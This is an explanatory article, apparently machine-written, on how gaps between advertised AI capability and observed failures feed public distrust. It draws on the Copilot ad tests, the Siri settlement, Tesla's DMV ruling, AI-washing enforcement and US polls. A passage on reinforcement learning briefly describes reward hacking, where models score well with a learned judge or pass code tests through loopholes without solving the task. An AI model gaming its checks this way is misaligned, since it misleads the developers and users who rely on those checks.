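# How the gap between advertised AI capability and observed failure fuels distrust

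## What the gap is and how distrust is measured

Many people in the United States and elsewhere expect artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or the companies that sell them, to fail or to mislead. This distrust has lasted even as the systems have improved and more people have started using them. A common explanation is the gap between advertised capability and observed failure. Advertised capability is what a company, its executives or its advertisements say an AI system can do or will soon do. An observed failure is an error that a person sees an AI system make, directly or in a recording, and recognises as an error. This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete, and testing it requires being clear about what counts as a gap and what a survey of "trust" measures.

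Microsoft's *Making every Windows 11 PC an AI PC* (2025) says a PC should be able to see what its user sees, offer guidance and take actions on the user's behalf. Microsoft's television advertisements, which ran during American football games, showed Copilot, the AI assistant in Windows 11, doing such things. In one, Copilot correctly identifies a microphone in a YouTube video. The technology site The Verge then spent a week giving Copilot the prompts from the advertisements. According to the summary in Slashdot's *Talking To Windows' Copilot AI Makes a Computer Feel Incompetent* (2025), Copilot mistook the microphone for an older model of the same make and, on two other occasions, for another company's product. It could not name the Saturn V rocket on a presentation slide, even though the words "Saturn V" were on the screen. When the testers asked about a photograph of a cave in Mexico,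 Copilot explained how to find the picture file about a third of the time, explained how to open a web browser twice, and gave advice on booking flights to Belize four times.

A Microsoft spokesperson replied that Copilot Actions, which works on files on the user's machine, was not yet available. All this describes Copilot as of November 2025, and later versions may well do better.

### Four gaps that look alike

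A viewer who tried the same prompts would conclude that the product does not work as shown. Four different situations could lead to that conclusion, and each reflects differently on the company.

The plainest kind of gap is a false claim about what a product can do now. In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a class action over AI features for its voice assistant Siri. Fortune (2026) reported that Apple had promoted the features at the launch of the iPhone 16 and then delayed them. The buyers who sued said that the features did not exist when Apple advertised them. Because Apple settled, no court ruled on that. But AFP's *Apple agrees to $250 million settlement over AI Siri claims* (2026) notes that the US advertising watchdog had already concluded that Apple falsely suggested the new Siri was "available now", a claim that anyone with the phone could check.

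Someone who has watched Copilot fail may reasonably doubt a forecast that is not yet due, but the failure does not show that the forecast is wrong. In the announcement that described the AI PC, Microsoft wrote that it believed talking to a computer would prove as transformative as the mouse and keyboard. No test of Copilot in 2025 could refute that, because Microsoft gave no date. Other forecasts have dates that are still years away. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium from Stanford HAI, cites experts who expect 30% of American adults to use an AI companion every day by 2040.

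Forecasts easily turn into false claims, sometimes through a change of tense. Apple planned to release the features later, but the watchdog read its advertisements as saying they were already available. *When AI marketing gets ahead of AI engineering* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes the Apple lawsuit as "a case about timing", in which Apple meant to release the features over time and the plaintiffs objected that it marketed them ahead of delivery. The settlement covers roughly 37 million devices. Apple presented the revamped assistant in June 2026, and MacRumors' *Siri Settlement Approved* (2026) gave September as the expected month of release, more than two years after Apple first showed it.

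Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, let developers compare systems. They cause a subtler confusion, because a truthfully reported score can still give buyers the wrong idea of how a system will perform in ordinary use. Test questions are usually complete and self-contained, whereas users leave out details they don't know are important, upload blurred photographs, and ask for jobs that take many steps. Errors accumulate over those steps. If a system gets 95% of single questions right and planning a family trip takes ten such steps, the chance of a faultless plan is 0.95^10, or about 60%, assuming that errors are independent and the system never corrects one. About four plans in ten would then contain a mistake, even though the advertised 95% is accurate.

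A demonstration can also hide the conditions that made it succeed. One of Microsoft's holiday commercials shows Copilot working with a smart-home control screen, a homeowners' association document and a photograph of an inflatable reindeer. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Made Another Copilot Ad*, the control screen belongs to a fictional company that Microsoft uses in internal case studies, and Microsoft confirmed that it had made up the document and the photograph for the commercial. When The Verge tried the prompts, Copilot described buttons that were not on the screen and abandoned calculations halfway. Viewers usually cannot see what the makers of a commercial arranged beforehand, but in a clip that Microsoft posted in November 2025, they can see Copilot recommend a setting for larger text and the presenter quickly set a different one by hand, as Neowin's *Microsoft's latest ad proves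 how useless Copilot on Windows 11 actually is* (2025) pointed out.

A user's disappointment may therefore be evidence of quite different things. False claims about what a product can do now and staged demonstrations reflect on the company's honesty. A benchmark score that does not carry over to everyday use reflects on the product, and perhaps on the company's choice of which score to publish. The Copilot test included more than one kind of failure. When Copilot misnamed the microphone, it failed at something the advertisement had shown working, whereas Microsoft's defence about files was that the feature had not yet arrived. A person at home has no easy way to tell these failures apart and little reason to try.

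### Why a bigger promise can make the same error worse

The standard model of such disappointments in marketing research is expectation disconfirmation, in which people judge a product by comparing its performance with what they expected. In the simplest version, satisfaction equals performance minus expectation. Richard Oliver set out the model in 1980 in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* and tested it on people's reactions to a flu vaccination programme.

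Two customers own the same hypothetical assistant, which handles six requests out of ten. One saw a cautious advertisement and expected five, so her satisfaction is 6 − 5 = +1. The other saw an ambitious advertisement and expected nine, so his is 6 − 9 = −3.

If the assistant makes one more error, performance drops to five, her score falls from +1 to 0, and his falls from −3 to −4. Both lose one point, so with simple subtraction an error lowers the score by the same amount whatever was promised, and the customer with the bigger promise was just unhappy already. For the error to lower his score more than hers, shortfalls must weigh more than surpluses of the same size. This is a reasonable assumption, because psychologists have often found that losses weigh more than equal gains. If each point of shortfall counts double, his score falls from −6 to −8 while hers still falls from +1 to 0, so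 the same error lowers his score by twice as much.

Oliver's own model has a complication that matters here. Expectation also sets a baseline: people who expect something good tend to rate it somewhat better. With E for expectation and P for performance, one can write this as

satisfaction = a × E + b × (P − E),

where a is the strength of the baseline effect and b the strength of the disappointment or pleasant surprise. The terms rearrange to b × P + (a − b) × E. A bigger promise lowers satisfaction only if b is larger than a. That is likely when the user can plainly see the error, as with a misnamed microphone. When quality is hard to judge, as with a summary of a long report the user has not read, the baseline may win and the inflated promise may even pay. This is why the definition of observed failure includes the words "and recognises as an error". An error that nobody notices disappoints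 nobody.

The model also doesn't easily explain lasting distrust, because people adjust their expectations. Suppose the customer who expected nine closes half the distance between expectation and experience with each use. His expectation falls from 9 to 7.5, then to 6.75, and soon approaches 6, the product's actual performance. He then accurately considers the assistant mediocre, but it no longer disappoints him. For him to stay disappointed, something has to raise his expectation again, such as a new advertisement, or he has to draw a conclusion about the company that lasts after his view of the product has changed.

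### Distrust, scepticism and well-placed trust

Unlike satisfaction, which is about a past use, trust is about the next one. From here on, distrust means a settled expectation that a system or its maker will fail or mislead. It is more than a lack of trust, since someone who has never tried Copilot may have no opinion of it. Scepticism is doubt about a particular claim, and evidence can change it. A sceptic who sees the microphone advertisement wants to try Copilot with her own microphone, and she revises her view if it gets it right. Someone who distrusts Microsoft may suspect that the same success was also arranged.

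Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable a system or speaker is. For the invented assistant above, it means expecting about six good answers in ten and checking the ones that matter. Expecting nine would be too much trust, and two too little. Engineers worked on this problem well before chatbots. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) reviews that work, including Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 distinction between misuse, where people rely on an automated system beyond its competence, and disuse, where they reject one that could have helped them. It also summarises a 2004 review by Lee and See, who proposed that trust in automation depends on what a system does, how it works and why its designers built it. A wrong answer about a cave bears on what the system does. An invented document in a commercial gives people a reason to wonder about its maker's motives,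 even if the product is good.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has objected for years to treating low trust as the problem and more trust as the cure. In a 2013 talk she called increasing trust a stupid aim. She wants more trust in the trustworthy and less in the untrustworthy, judged by whether they are competent, honest and reliable. The public can trust a system or company whether or not it is trustworthy. The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted him too much. By this standard, we can't tell whether a survey showing low trust in AI is good or bad news without knowing how far AI deserved to be trusted.

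It also matters whether people are trusting a single answer, a product, the company behind the product, or the institutions that are supposed to oversee the company. One person can trust some of these and not others. A student may rely on Copilot to fix her spelling, disbelieve Microsoft's advertisements, and doubt that any regulator would act if Microsoft broke the rules.

### What the surveys found

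Three American polling series show the trend that needs explaining. All three use probability samples, meaning the pollsters recruit people at random instead of letting anyone sign up.

In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, 52% felt more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, and 9% felt more excited than concerned (McClain and Park, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). In a Quinnipiac University telephone survey of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March 2026, 21% thought they could trust information generated by AI most or almost all of the time (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Gallup interviewed 3,270 adults on 4–11 May 2026 for its yearly survey with Bentley University. The share who believe that AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026 (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026).

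None of these figures strictly measures distrust. Quinnipiac's question comes closest because it is about answers, but the 49% of respondents who chose "only some of the time" gave the answer that an accurate judge of an unreliable tool should give. The 27% who said "hardly ever" are better candidates for distrust. Pew asked about a feeling, and someone who thinks AI works extremely well might be the most concerned, for instance because it could do her job. Gallup's harm question is about effects on society. Gallup also found that 27% trust businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly. Stanford HAI reports that 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54%.

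Poll answers that look like distrust can have other explanations. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, while trust in its information barely moved. People can use a source and check it, so this need not be the contradiction that a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University called it. In the same poll, 81% said they would want both a human and an AI tool to read medical scans even if the AI had proved more accurate, and 3% would want the AI alone. Patients might want both because the two are likely to miss different things, though another of the university's computer scientists took the result as a sign of low trust.

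Question wording affects poll results considerably. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer when it asked about AI's effect on daily life, and 55% expected more harm than good, while 34% expected more good. Gallup offered a middle answer, which 52% chose, and only 9% gave the positive one. For this reason, Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five probability surveys and found more negative than positive answers in every one. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), which was not part of that comparison, found a nearly even split in early October, with 46% viewing AI favourably and 45% unfavourably. A month earlier, the figures were 42% and 51%. Perhaps people can view AI favourably and still expect it to do harm. Comparisons over time are safer within one survey series than across several.

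The table sets the figures from McClain and Park beside those from Gallup for the years in which both are available, in per cent.

| Year | More concerned than excited: all adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 50–64 | More harm than good: all adults | Ages 18–29 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 59 | 40 | 30 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 52 | 31 | 36 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 47 | 39 | 47 |

Neither an accumulation of broken promises nor growing familiarity with AI explains both movements in the Gallup series, which fell by nine points and then rose by eight. If distrust grew with each broken promise, the series should have risen throughout, because companies kept making promises in those years (Apple's Siri campaign dates from 2024). Bentley-Gallup's *Public desire for businesses to speak out hits new low* (2024) quotes a senior partner at Gallup who connected the falling worry with people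 getting to know AI better. But worry rose again even as the share of Americans who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI grew from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026.

In Pew's series, by contrast, the concerned share rose from 38% in December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 52% the following summer, and has stayed within two points of that level since. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) records that the question was worded differently in 2021, but the jump came between later surveys, so the change in wording cannot explain it. The stable overall figure hides large changes within age groups, which an account that treats the public as uniformly disappointed will miss. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Gallup's figures for young adults also rose, even between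 2023 and 2025, when the national figure was falling.

Two further findings don't fit well with the idea that people are simply disappointed in AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 51% of respondents said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 8% said slower. That question covers the whole field, so someone could be surprised by the pace and still be annoyed with a product like Copilot. Gallup's finding is harder to dismiss. Fewer people in 2026 than in 2023 thought AI did worse than humans at driving a car (down seven points), giving financial advice (down six) or giving medical advice (down five). Opinions of what AI can do had improved, but belief in harm was back to about where it had started.

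There are four competing explanations for this distrust. The first is that the industry earned it by overclaiming, at worst through AI washing, which means claiming that a product uses AI when it doesn't, or that it uses better AI than it does. The second is that the products people have used may be weak, out of date or uneven, succeeding at tasks that people find hard and failing at ones they find easy. The third is that people object to who controls AI and to what it will do to their jobs, regardless of how well it performs. The fourth is that many people take the companies' own warnings of danger for fear-based marketing, a way of advertising how powerful the product is.

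## The view that the industry earned its distrust by overclaiming

Many critics of AI companies think the public is right to distrust the companies. They argue that the companies profit from overstating what their systems can do and have done so repeatedly, that people who bought or tried the products noticed, and that anyone who catches a speaker exaggerating should believe that speaker less the next time. If all of this is true, low trust in AI accurately reflects the companies' record, and they can raise trust only by improving that record.

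The last premise is a matter of probability. Suppose that 95% of careful companies' claims are true, compared with 60% of careless companies' claims, and that a customer is 80% sure a company is careful before she catches it in a false claim. The chance that the company is careful and made a false claim is 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04, and the chance that it is careless and made one is 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08, so she should now be only one-third sure that it is careful. A second false claim lowers that to about 6%. True claims raise her confidence, but it takes between four and five of them to offset one false claim. The numbers are invented, but the imbalance appears whenever careful companies rarely make false claims. Her doubt about the company needn't fade the way disappointment with a product does.

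### Who makes the argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the most nuanced version of this view in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They define snake oil as AI that "does not and cannot work as advertised". Their main target is predictive AI, software that claims to forecast what a person will do, such as commit another crime or succeed in a job. They argue that it often does little better than simple rules, because people's futures depend on events that no dataset contains. They consider generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, a real advance that companies oversell. They also blame researchers for flawed studies and journalists for repeating press releases. In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI, like electricity, will transform society over decades because organisations change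 slowly, which would mean that much of the exaggeration is about speed.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, go much further in *The AI Con* (2025). They regard "AI" as a marketing term for a collection of unrelated technologies, and they call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines", which string together likely words without understanding them. They think the hype benefits those who spread it. An employer who believes software can replace staff may cut jobs or pay whether or not it can do the work.

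Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and former professor at New York University, has focused on reliability. In *Rebooting AI* (2019), he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis explained why overstatement is easy to believe. People readily attribute minds to machines, mistake progress on an easy version of a problem for progress on the hard one, and assume a system will always work if it sometimes does. In *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), Marcus accused companies of using hype to raise money and hold off regulation.

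These critics would give the public different advice. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports distrust of particular products, especially predictive ones, while Bender and Hanna's supports distrust of anything sold as AI. Marcus thinks machines with general intelligence are possible but that current methods won't produce them on their own, so his argument is mostly about companies' timetables and how far to rely on today's systems.

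Researchers made similar promises long before there was much of an industry to profit from them. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which did not happen until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The US government cut its funding for machine translation after a critical report in 1966, and the British government cut most of its support for AI after the mathematician James Lighthill reported in 1973 that results had fallen far short of what researchers had promised. In the 1980s, companies sold expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. The market for the specialised computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, and American military funding for AI fell soon afterwards. These periods of lost funding, known as AI winters, show that broken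 promises can cost the field money. But it was mainly funders and investors who lost faith, so the AI winters are little evidence of how the general public reacts.

### What companies claimed and what came of it

The clearest ruling was against Tesla. From May 2021, the company advertised driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and said the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) brought a case against Tesla, and in December 2025 it adopted an administrative law judge's conclusion that the names were misleading and broke state law. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the cars could not drive themselves when Tesla ran the advertisements and still could not. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension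 after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the ruling's description of "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The California DMV decided not to suspend the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to change its wording before the sales suspension took effect. Tesla had already renamed one product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and it then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. The DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that this was enough to avoid the suspension. Tesla has since sued the agency, arguing that the ruling baselessly portrays it as a fraud, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

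Apple's advertising for Siri cost the company far more but led to no court ruling. Apple put "Available Now" at the top of its web page for Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, and below that described a Siri that could understand what was on the screen and act across apps. The National Advertising Division's *Apple Intelligence* (2025), a decision by the advertising industry's own review body, records when the features arrived. The iPhone 16 went on sale in September 2024 with none of them. Apple released the first in late October, the image tools in December and a feature for sorting notifications at the end of March 2025. The new Siri had still not appeared when the division issued its decision that April. Apple pointed to a footnote in small print at the bottom of the page about "the coming months". The division replied that a disclosure cannot contradict the main claim. Apple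 disagreed with some of the findings but followed the recommendations. It also withdrew its commercial for the new Siri, so the division never judged whether the demonstration in it was accurate.

In the class action that followed, according to the buyers' lawyers, Apple argued that it had already delivered nearly two dozen Apple Intelligence features and had said from the start that the rest would come over time (Clarkson, Hart, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval*). The $250 million settlement left that defence untested. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) contains no finding on the merits and no admission of liability. Buyers have until 21 December 2026 to claim, and the court will hold its final hearing in 2027.

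The Apple case also offers some evidence on whether exaggeration is profitable. According to *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026), experts hired by the buyers' lawyers estimated that the promised Siri features had made people overpay by $61.06 per phone. That comes to about $2.3 billion across the roughly 37 million phones in the case, or nine times the settlement. No court tested the estimate, and it leaves out any damage to Apple's reputation. But even if the true figure were a quarter as large, Apple would have taken in more than twice what it agreed to pay back.

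Google's best-known case is a December 2023 video in which Gemini, its new AI model, seemed to watch a man's hands, comment on his drawings and spot a sleight-of-hand trick. A caption at the start disclosed that Google had shortened the sequences. According to *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, viewers had to click "more" under the video to read that Google had also cut the delays and trimmed Gemini's answers. A linked blog post explained that Google's staff had given Gemini still images and typed prompts. In the video, Gemini names the game rock, paper, scissors after the man silently makes the gestures, but according to the post, staff had shown it photographs of all three gestures together and added a hint that it was a game. After the National Advertising Division opened an inquiry, Google unlisted the video, which hides it from searches but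 leaves it open to anyone with the link.

Google's trouble with AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, reached many more people. When Google launched them to all American users in May 2024, it promised to do the searching for them. Within days, people were sharing answers that advised them to put glue on pizza and eat a small rock every day. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained that the system had treated a forum joke and a satirical article as fact, and that some other screenshots were fake. Google made more than a dozen changes and kept the feature, which it said had two billion monthly users by July 2025. No regulator ruled on the matter, and Google had labelled the answers experimental, so the episode is better evidence of unreliability than of false advertising. But the errors were obvious to anyone who saw them, unlike the small print on an Apple web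 page.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has mostly pursued smaller companies. In September 2024 it launched "Operation AI Comply" with five cases, and its chair, Lina Khan, said "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books". DoNotPay, which sold an "AI lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that independent testing found it was 53% accurate, barely better than chance.

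This effort continued after a change of government, with some trimming. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened innovation. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, according to the trade site Everything-PR. The FTC had objected to Rytr's tool because it could write fake reviews, so setting aside the order is little evidence of how the agency treats exaggerated claims. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen FTC cases connected with AI washing in 2025 alone, many of them over claims made to other businesses. The penalties companies actually pay can be tiny. AI Law Wiki's *FTC Air AI Settlement 2026* lists a judgment of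 $18 million against the sellers of an AI business tool, who will pay $50,000 because they cannot afford more.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) treats AI washing as a fraud on investors. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000. Delphia had told clients that its AI used their personal data to predict which companies would do well, but the SEC found that it had no such capability. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sold voice-ordering systems to drive-through restaurants, had misled investors about how much human help its system needed. As of August 2026, Fleischaker describes AI misrepresentation as a priority for the SEC's technology unit and notes that private investors have filed several AI-washing suits this year.

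These cases are good evidence that AI companies have overclaimed repeatedly and that doing so can cost them little. They are weak evidence of how often it happens, because regulators and reporters pick out claims that look false and nobody has counted the true ones. A customer deciding how far to believe the next advertisement needs to know what proportion of claims are false. The companies also have little in common, so someone who trusts ChatGPT less because an investment adviser lied about its software is judging it by a shared label. That may be fairer than it sounds, because a company that puts "AI" on its product hopes to benefit from some of the credibility other companies' systems have earned.

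### False promises and late ones

Some of these claims have since come true. Apple released the new assistant, now called Siri AI, on 14 September 2026, and it could answer complex questions in early testing, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). The public release is still a "beta", or unfinished, version, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026). Siri AI runs on the iPhone 16 models and the iPhone 15 Pro, according to the release notes in 9to5Mac's *iOS 27*, so most of the buyers in the lawsuit who kept their phones could now use what Apple had advertised. Those who had already replaced their phones never got it on the ones they had bought for it. iPhone owners in the European Union don't have it on their phones either, which Apple blames on EU competition rules in *Due to DMA,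 Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026).

Apple's promise was therefore late as a forecast and false as a description of the phones on sale in September 2024. It would look worse if a Bloomberg report that Nover cites in *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises* is right that the technology was then a "barely working prototype". The National Advertising Division requires a company to have support for a claim when it makes it, so it criticised Apple even over features that had arrived by the time of its decision.

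The capability shown in the Gemini video also became real later. In December 2023, Google used editing to simulate live conversation about what a phone's camera sees. OpenAI was selling that feature to ChatGPT subscribers a year later, and Google added it to Gemini in 2025. Tesla's promise has not held up as well, and each missed date makes it harder to describe such a promise as merely late. In 2019 Elon Musk, its chief executive, predicted that more than a million Teslas would be capable of working as robotaxis the following year. Six years later, the California DMV still found that the cars in its case could not drive themselves.

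A delay should damage trust less than a lie, provided people can tell the two apart, because even careful companies often miss deadlines. If careful companies are late with 20% of their promises and careless ones with 40%, a customer who was 80% sure that a company was careful should still be 67% sure after one delay, compared with 33% after the false claim in the earlier example. People seem to make a similar distinction. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow had participants play a money game over several rounds with a partner who at first let them down. Participants regained their trust once the partner had behaved well for a while, but if the partner had also deceived them, their trust never fully recovered. The game involved strangers and small sums, so the result may not apply to a company with millions of customers. If it does, the arrival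 of Siri AI will more easily win back buyers who thought Apple had been too optimistic than those who thought it had faked a product.

The sceptics' own forecasts deserve the same scrutiny. In 2020 Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller published a paper arguing that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. In an appendix, they showed that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, could not complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. By the time the paper appeared, OpenAI had described GPT-3, which added two-digit numbers almost perfectly. In 2022 Marcus listed five tasks that he expected AI to be unable to do in 2029. One was turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, which AI systems now do. Another was writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. AI agents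 now write longer programs, though few human teams would meet the bug-free requirement.

None of this excuses a false advertisement. Bender and Koller can also reply that adding numbers correctly is different from understanding them, which was their main point. But anyone who dismissed every company forecast as hype would have been badly wrong about mathematics and programming. Of the critics' positions, Narayanan and Kapoor's has held up best, partly because they never denied that chatbots would improve. Their main complaint is about predictive AI, and a better chatbot does not make it easier to predict from an application form who will be a good employee in three years. The case for doubting that a product can already do what its maker advertises is therefore much stronger than the case for doubting that AI will ever do it.

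### Did the public notice?

A long record of overclaiming can't lower the trust of people who never heard about it. The Apple settlement gives a rough idea of how many customers felt misled, because claimants must state that they expected a Siri feature when they bought the phone and did not receive it. After the maximum legal fees and estimated costs, about $174 million of the fund remains, enough to pay $61.06 each on about 2.8 million phones, or 8% of those eligible. Lake reports that the buyers' lawyers expect to pay at least that much per phone, so they must expect claims on no more than about 8% of phones, even though the settlement's administrator set out to notify nearly every buyer directly.

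The other 92% may still have minded, since most people ignore such notices whatever the case is about. In a 2019 study of consumer class actions, the FTC found that the median share of notified customers who filed claims was 9%. Some of those who do claim may also have felt disappointed only after they heard about the money. But the Siri features did matter to at least some buyers beforehand. According to Clarkson and colleagues, the complaint cites a Morgan Stanley survey in which prospective iPhone buyers were more interested in the upgraded Siri than in any other Apple Intelligence feature.

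The timing of the distrust is a bigger problem for the argument. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It*, a collection of polls by a group that campaigns for regulation, includes a December 2021 poll in which more than 70% of respondents distrusted AI for self-driving buses and aircraft autopilots, and nearly 60% distrusted it for loan applications. In an August 2023 poll, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves on AI. Both polls came before the Gemini video, AI Overviews, Apple's Siri campaign and every FTC and SEC case described above. Of the examples above, only Tesla's advertising is old enough to have influenced the answers. The later cases may have confirmed or prolonged people's suspicions, but they can't have created them. A defender of the argument could plausibly reply that people had already learned to discount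 technology companies' promises, from social media for example, but that would make the distrust a judgement on technology companies in general, and only partly on their claims about AI.

Writers who say the AI industry brought distrust on itself do not always mean that it exaggerated what AI can do. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, blames "fearmongering and out-of-touch outbursts", along with what people have learned about AI's effects on jobs, creative work and the environment. Public Citizen blames companies for talking up disruption and for launching products with little care for the public. None of the polls in its collection includes a question about whether companies exaggerate what their products can do. Tangermann's claim that people trust AI less the more they see of it is close to the overclaiming argument. He supports it with the rise in Pew's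 figure for concern since 2021, but that figure has barely moved since the summer of 2023.

Overclaiming is more likely to cause distrust through personal experience than through news of rulings and settlements. A driver whose "Full Self-Driving" car keeps alerting him to watch the road doesn't need to hear about a California DMV decision, and someone who bought an iPhone 16 for the new Siri knew for two years that it hadn't arrived. Such people have seen a promise fail firsthand, even if they can't easily tell whether the company lied, missed its schedule or made a weak product.

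## The view that users judge AI by weak, old or uneven products

A company can describe its best system honestly while most of the public uses a much worse one. On this view, people accurately describe the AI failures they have seen but wrongly take them as typical of AI in general. The failures came from a free product, an old model, or a task that even good models do badly. When these people later hear a true account of what the best systems can do, they assume it is more exaggeration.

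Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later led the AI team behind Tesla's Autopilot, made the best-known case for this view in a social media post in April 2026.

### Two groups with different evidence

Karpathy thought many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in 2025 and based their opinion of AI on it. They laughed at its hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and shared videos of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken version, fumbling a simple question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash. He didn't dispute those failures, but he thought they revealed little about the newest systems.

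ChatGPT's voice mode was a particularly poor sample of what AI could do. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, pointed out that it ran on a much older and weaker model than the rest of ChatGPT. Its self-reported knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends, was April 2024, so people who talked to it in April 2026 were using a model whose information was two years old.

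Karpathy did not think paying would solve the problem for everyone, because even subscribers at $200 a month would see the most dramatic gains only in technical work such as programming, mathematics and research. Search, writing and everyday advice had improved less. The people most impressed by AI both paid for the best systems and used them for technical work. They had watched coding agents, which write and run programs over many steps without waiting for instructions, finish work that would normally take days or weeks. One of his examples was OpenAI's Codex working alone for an hour to reorganise a whole code base.

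He concluded that the two groups were talking past each other because each was accurately describing a different system. Two users can also give different but accurate accounts of the same system. Suppose a hypothetical model succeeds at 95% of programming tasks and 60% of everyday requests. A programmer who uses it for programming nine times out of ten will see it succeed about 92% of the time, while someone with the opposite mix will see it succeed about 64% of the time.

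Karpathy is a more credible witness because he had recently sided with the sceptics. In October 2025 he warned that many companies were exaggerating what agents could do. "Overall, the models are not there," he said, and he accused the industry of pretending that its "slop" was amazing (Roytburg, 2025, *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*). He changed his mind about coding agents within months. In a later interview, quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he said that the models available in December 2025 had changed things fundamentally, and that he could no longer remember when he had last corrected one. A member of the public who dismissed the claims about agents in October would have agreed with him then, but that view would have been out of date by January.

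### Why checkable tasks improve fastest

Karpathy explains the uneven progress through reinforcement learning, or training by reward. A model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to produce more attempts like the high-scoring ones. Programming suits this method because a computer can do the scoring by checking whether the new code passes a set of tests. In mathematics, a computer can compare a final answer with the known one or check a formal proof line by line.

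In a common version called group relative policy optimization, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the training procedure compares each attempt with the group's average. Leaving out a scaling step,

advantage of an attempt = its reward − the group's average reward.

If two of eight attempts pass the tests, and a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25. Each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. Training makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so developers need a large supply of problems at the right level of difficulty. In programming and mathematics, they can produce that supply, and computers can score the attempts continuously.

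Nobody can write a test for a letter of condolence like the ones used for code. People can compare two letters, but they are slow and they disagree. If each judge picks the better letter 60% of the time, a majority vote needs about 65 independent judges to be right 95% of the time. Developers can train a second model to imitate the judges, but the first model may then learn to score well with the second without writing better letters. Tests for code also have loopholes that can let an agent pass without solving the problem, but developers can close a loophole once they find it.

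Commercial incentives have the same effect. Karpathy argued that businesses pay more for technical work than for everyday advice, so AI companies assign most of their staff to improving their models' technical work. He said users are "slightly at the mercy" of whatever the laboratories put into training. Dubach gives the example of chess, at which OpenAI's models became much better between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

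On this account, programming improved first because progress in everyday advice costs more and brings in less money, though such progress is still possible.

### The car wash question

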